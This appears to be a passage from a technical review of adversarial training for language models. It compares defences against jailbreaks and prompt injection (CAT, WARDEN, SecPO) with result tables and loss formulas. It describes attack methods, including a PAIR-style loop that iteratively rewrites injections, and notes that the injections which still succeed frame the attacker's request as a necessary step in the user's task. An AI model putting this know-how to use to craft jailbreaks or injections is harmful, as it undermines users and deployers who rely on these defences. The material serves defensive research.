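| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Reply quality, CAT | Reply quality, ER-CAT |
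|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

On Vicuna, the change greatly improves ordinary replies but makes the model somewhat less robust. Llama-2 becomes more robust with little loss of quality, while Llama-3.1 gains very little robustness and loses a lot of quality. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, which could itself explain a shift towards better replies. Changing the strength of the new penalty had no clear effect, so these experiments offer little support for the theory.

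### More weight for the hardest attacks

A different approach keeps the continuous attack and changes how training combines the losses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduce WARDEN, which minimises the worst average loss that anyone could get by reweighting the training examples. The new weights can differ from equal weights by a KL divergence of at most r. For each batch, the loss becomes

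λr + (λ + κ) · log( average of exp(L/(λ + κ)) )

where L is the loss on one attacked example, λ controls the reweighting and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Training either learns λ or computes the best value at each step. Each example's influence is proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)). For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight if λ + κ is 1, but 55% if it is 10.

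WARDEN helped most where the original method left the model vulnerable. Adding it to CAPO reduced the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr and from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B. With CAT on Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the rate from 6.3% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless questions. The other version reduced the rate to 4.5% and kept the model's ordinary abilities close to those of the model trained with CAT alone.

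In image training, GAIRAT's extra weight on vulnerable examples produced gradient masking. Masking is unlikely to explain all of WARDEN's gain, because its tests included human-written jailbreaks, which do not depend on gradients. But the tests left out PAIR and a similar attack, TAP, which were among the attacks that most often broke CAT in the *MixAT* experiments. They also reported an average over attacks instead of counting a success by any one of them, so WARDEN may leave the same gaps as CAT.

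### Prompt injection: embeddings against text

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried using continuous attacks in training to defend against prompt injection, but then abandoned them. They started from Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains a model on fixed injection templates. For each example, the model learns to prefer a reply that answers the user over one that follows the injected instruction.

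Their continuous attack inserted ten extra embeddings into the injected text and adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the bad reply more probable. They tried three positions on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy on exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and the attack success rate on a static test with six fixed kinds of injection:

| Training attack | Steps | Exam questions | Mathematics | Attack success |
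|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | – | 46.7% | 84.4% | 1.8% |
| Continuous, random gaps | 5 | 45.3% | 82.6% | 7.0% |
| Continuous, random gaps | 10 | 40.4% | 79.8% | 4.4% |
| Continuous, between sentences | 5 | 45.2% | 83.0% | 3.3% |
| Continuous, between sentences | 10 | 25.9% | 69.7% | 2.2% |
| Continuous, at the end | 5 | 46.7% | 83.5% | 4.4% |
| Continuous, at the end | 10 | 38.9% | 80.4% | 2.2% |

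None of the six versions did as well as fixed text attacks on this test. Taking more steps always improved security but damaged the model's other abilities, sometimes severely. That damage is a drawback of these versions regardless of which security test is used.

The security figures are less informative, because a static test is weak evidence of how a model handles an attacker who adapts. Adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign on 85–95% of examples, despite its strong static result of 1.8%. A model that Chen and colleagues later trained on text attacks found by search did slightly worse on the static test, at 2.3%, but far better against adaptive attacks. The continuous versions were never tested against adaptive attacks. They also differ from CAT, which alters existing embeddings within a fixed budget and also trains on ordinary conversations.

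Chen and colleagues then trained on attacks found by search. For every training example, their version of PAIR:

1. asks an attacking language model for eight versions of the injection;
2. runs the current model on all eight;
3. asks another language model to score how far each reply followed the injection;
4. uses the scores to write better versions, for 30 rounds in total.

Training uses the best of these 240 attempts. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. The searches for a whole batch run in parallel, which saves time without weakening the attack. The continuous attack, by contrast, saves computation by solving a different problem.

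### Removing the pull towards the undefended model

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses DPO, a standard method for training a model on pairs of good and bad replies. Its loss is −log s(m), where s(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

m = β · [ log (p(good | x′) / p₀(good | x′)) − log (p(bad | x′) / p₀(bad | x′)) ]

Here x′ is the input with the injection, p is the model in training and p₀ is the undefended model. The comparison with p₀ is meant to preserve the model's abilities. But p₀ often follows injections, so the comparison also pushes p towards insecure behaviour.

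An ideal model would ignore the injection and reply as the undefended model does to the clean input x. The new loss, SecPO, therefore replaces p₀(· | x′) with p₀(· | x) and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the undefended model's lead, meaning the log-probability of the good reply minus that of the bad one, is −40 with the injection and +60 without it, and β is 0.1, as in the experiments. Training starts from the undefended model, so m is 0 under DPO and −10 under SecPO. Once training has raised the lead on the injected input to +10, m is 5 under DPO and −5 under SecPO. The value of s(−m), which sets how strongly training raises the lead on this example, is then 0.007 under DPO and 0.993 under SecPO. DPO has almost stopped raising the lead at only +10, while SecPO continues towards the +60 the undefended model had on clean input, and beyond.

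For a single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push in the same direction and differ only in strength. Across a batch, SecPO gives more weight to examples where the injection strongly affected the undefended model. In one comparison, DPO reduced the log-probability of bad replies to about −400, and SecPO reduced it to about −700.

Like Wu and colleagues' methods for images, SecPO keeps a strong attack and changes the loss. But Wu and colleagues wanted a lower robustness loss, and SecPO's loss is higher than DPO's for the same predictions. At the start of the example above, the loss is 0.69 under DPO and 10 under SecPO. SecPO's benefit seems to come from giving the model a better target and continuing to push it towards that target.

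### Stronger attack or better loss?

Chen and colleagues tested the models on 1,024 examples with three adaptive attacks that they had not used in training. Genetic search and TAP could make up to 800 attempts per example. PISmith, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, had ten. The attacker succeeded if any attempt did:

| Model | Training attack | Loss | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
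|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed text | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Searched text | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Searched text | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed text | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched text | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched text | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

The stronger training attack and the new loss both reduce the success rate of attacks. On Llama, the training attack accounts for most of the reduction in percentage points. Under genetic search, it lowers the success rate by 60 points, and the new loss lowers it by another 17. On the larger Qwen model, the new loss contributes more under genetic search, lowering the success rate by 48 points compared with 33 for the training attack.

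Qwen trained on attacks that the search had found against Llama, which may have been weaker against Qwen. *MixAT* also found that outdated attacks give less protection. With the new loss, however, Qwen was almost as secure as Llama under genetic search and TAP. Training could therefore take much less compute if it reused stored attacks, as long as the loss works well with them.

The table has no row for fixed attacks with the SecPO loss, so it is unclear how much the new loss would achieve alone, or whether it works mainly in combination with strong attacks. On two static tests with Qwen acting as an agent, SecPO with fixed attacks reduced attack success from 2.2% to 0.7% on one and from 4.8% to 1.1% on the other. Those tests have the same weakness as the static test above.

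TAP and genetic search, like PAIR, use language models to rewrite the text, guided by scores, so these attacks are partly familiar to the trained model. PISmith differs more from PAIR. Chen and colleagues also tried GCG with full access to Llama's weights. It succeeded on 8.7% of examples after training on searched attacks with DPO and 5.8% with SecPO, so some protection extends to attacks that use gradients.

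The gains did not come from the models becoming more cautious in general. Llama's average score on six ordinary benchmarks was 46.9% before any defence and 47.5% after the full method. When Qwen acted as a tool-using agent, genetic search succeeded on 8.8% of 80 tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The injections that still worked often presented the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's own task.

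### Jailbreaks and injections are different problems

These results do not show that continuous training fails against jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and Chen and colleagues assume that the model knows which text is untrusted, so it only has to ignore instructions in that text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model has to judge whether the request itself is harmful. This helps explain why training against jailbreaks often makes models refuse harmless requests.

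The SecPO loss also depends on having a clean version of the input. After an injection is removed, the undefended model's answer to the remaining legitimate request is a good target. A jailbreak prompt, however, is still a harmful request after its suffix is removed. CAPO already uses the original model's response to the unattacked request, but this works well only if that model refuses plain harmful requests. Undefended Zephyr complied with 85% of them in the *MixAT* tests.

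Success rates from the two fields are not comparable either. The jailbreak studies mostly used 40 requests from one benchmark, and the attacks search in different ways. Xhonneux and colleagues say GCG can run a model hundreds of thousands of times to find one suffix. In the SecPO tests, genetic search had a language model rewrite the injection for up to 800 attempts. A defence with a 5% success rate under GCG is therefore not necessarily stronger than one with a 12% rate under genetic search.

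Training on continuous attacks is more directly useful when attackers have a model's weights, because those attackers can alter embeddings themselves. When attackers can only supply text, the best evidence supports training on strong text attacks and adding continuous attacks, which take little extra compute. MixAT supports this combination for jailbreaks, but no one has tried it against prompt injection. A fair test would run a continuous attack on injections already found by search, train with the SecPO loss, and evaluate the model with adaptive text attacks.
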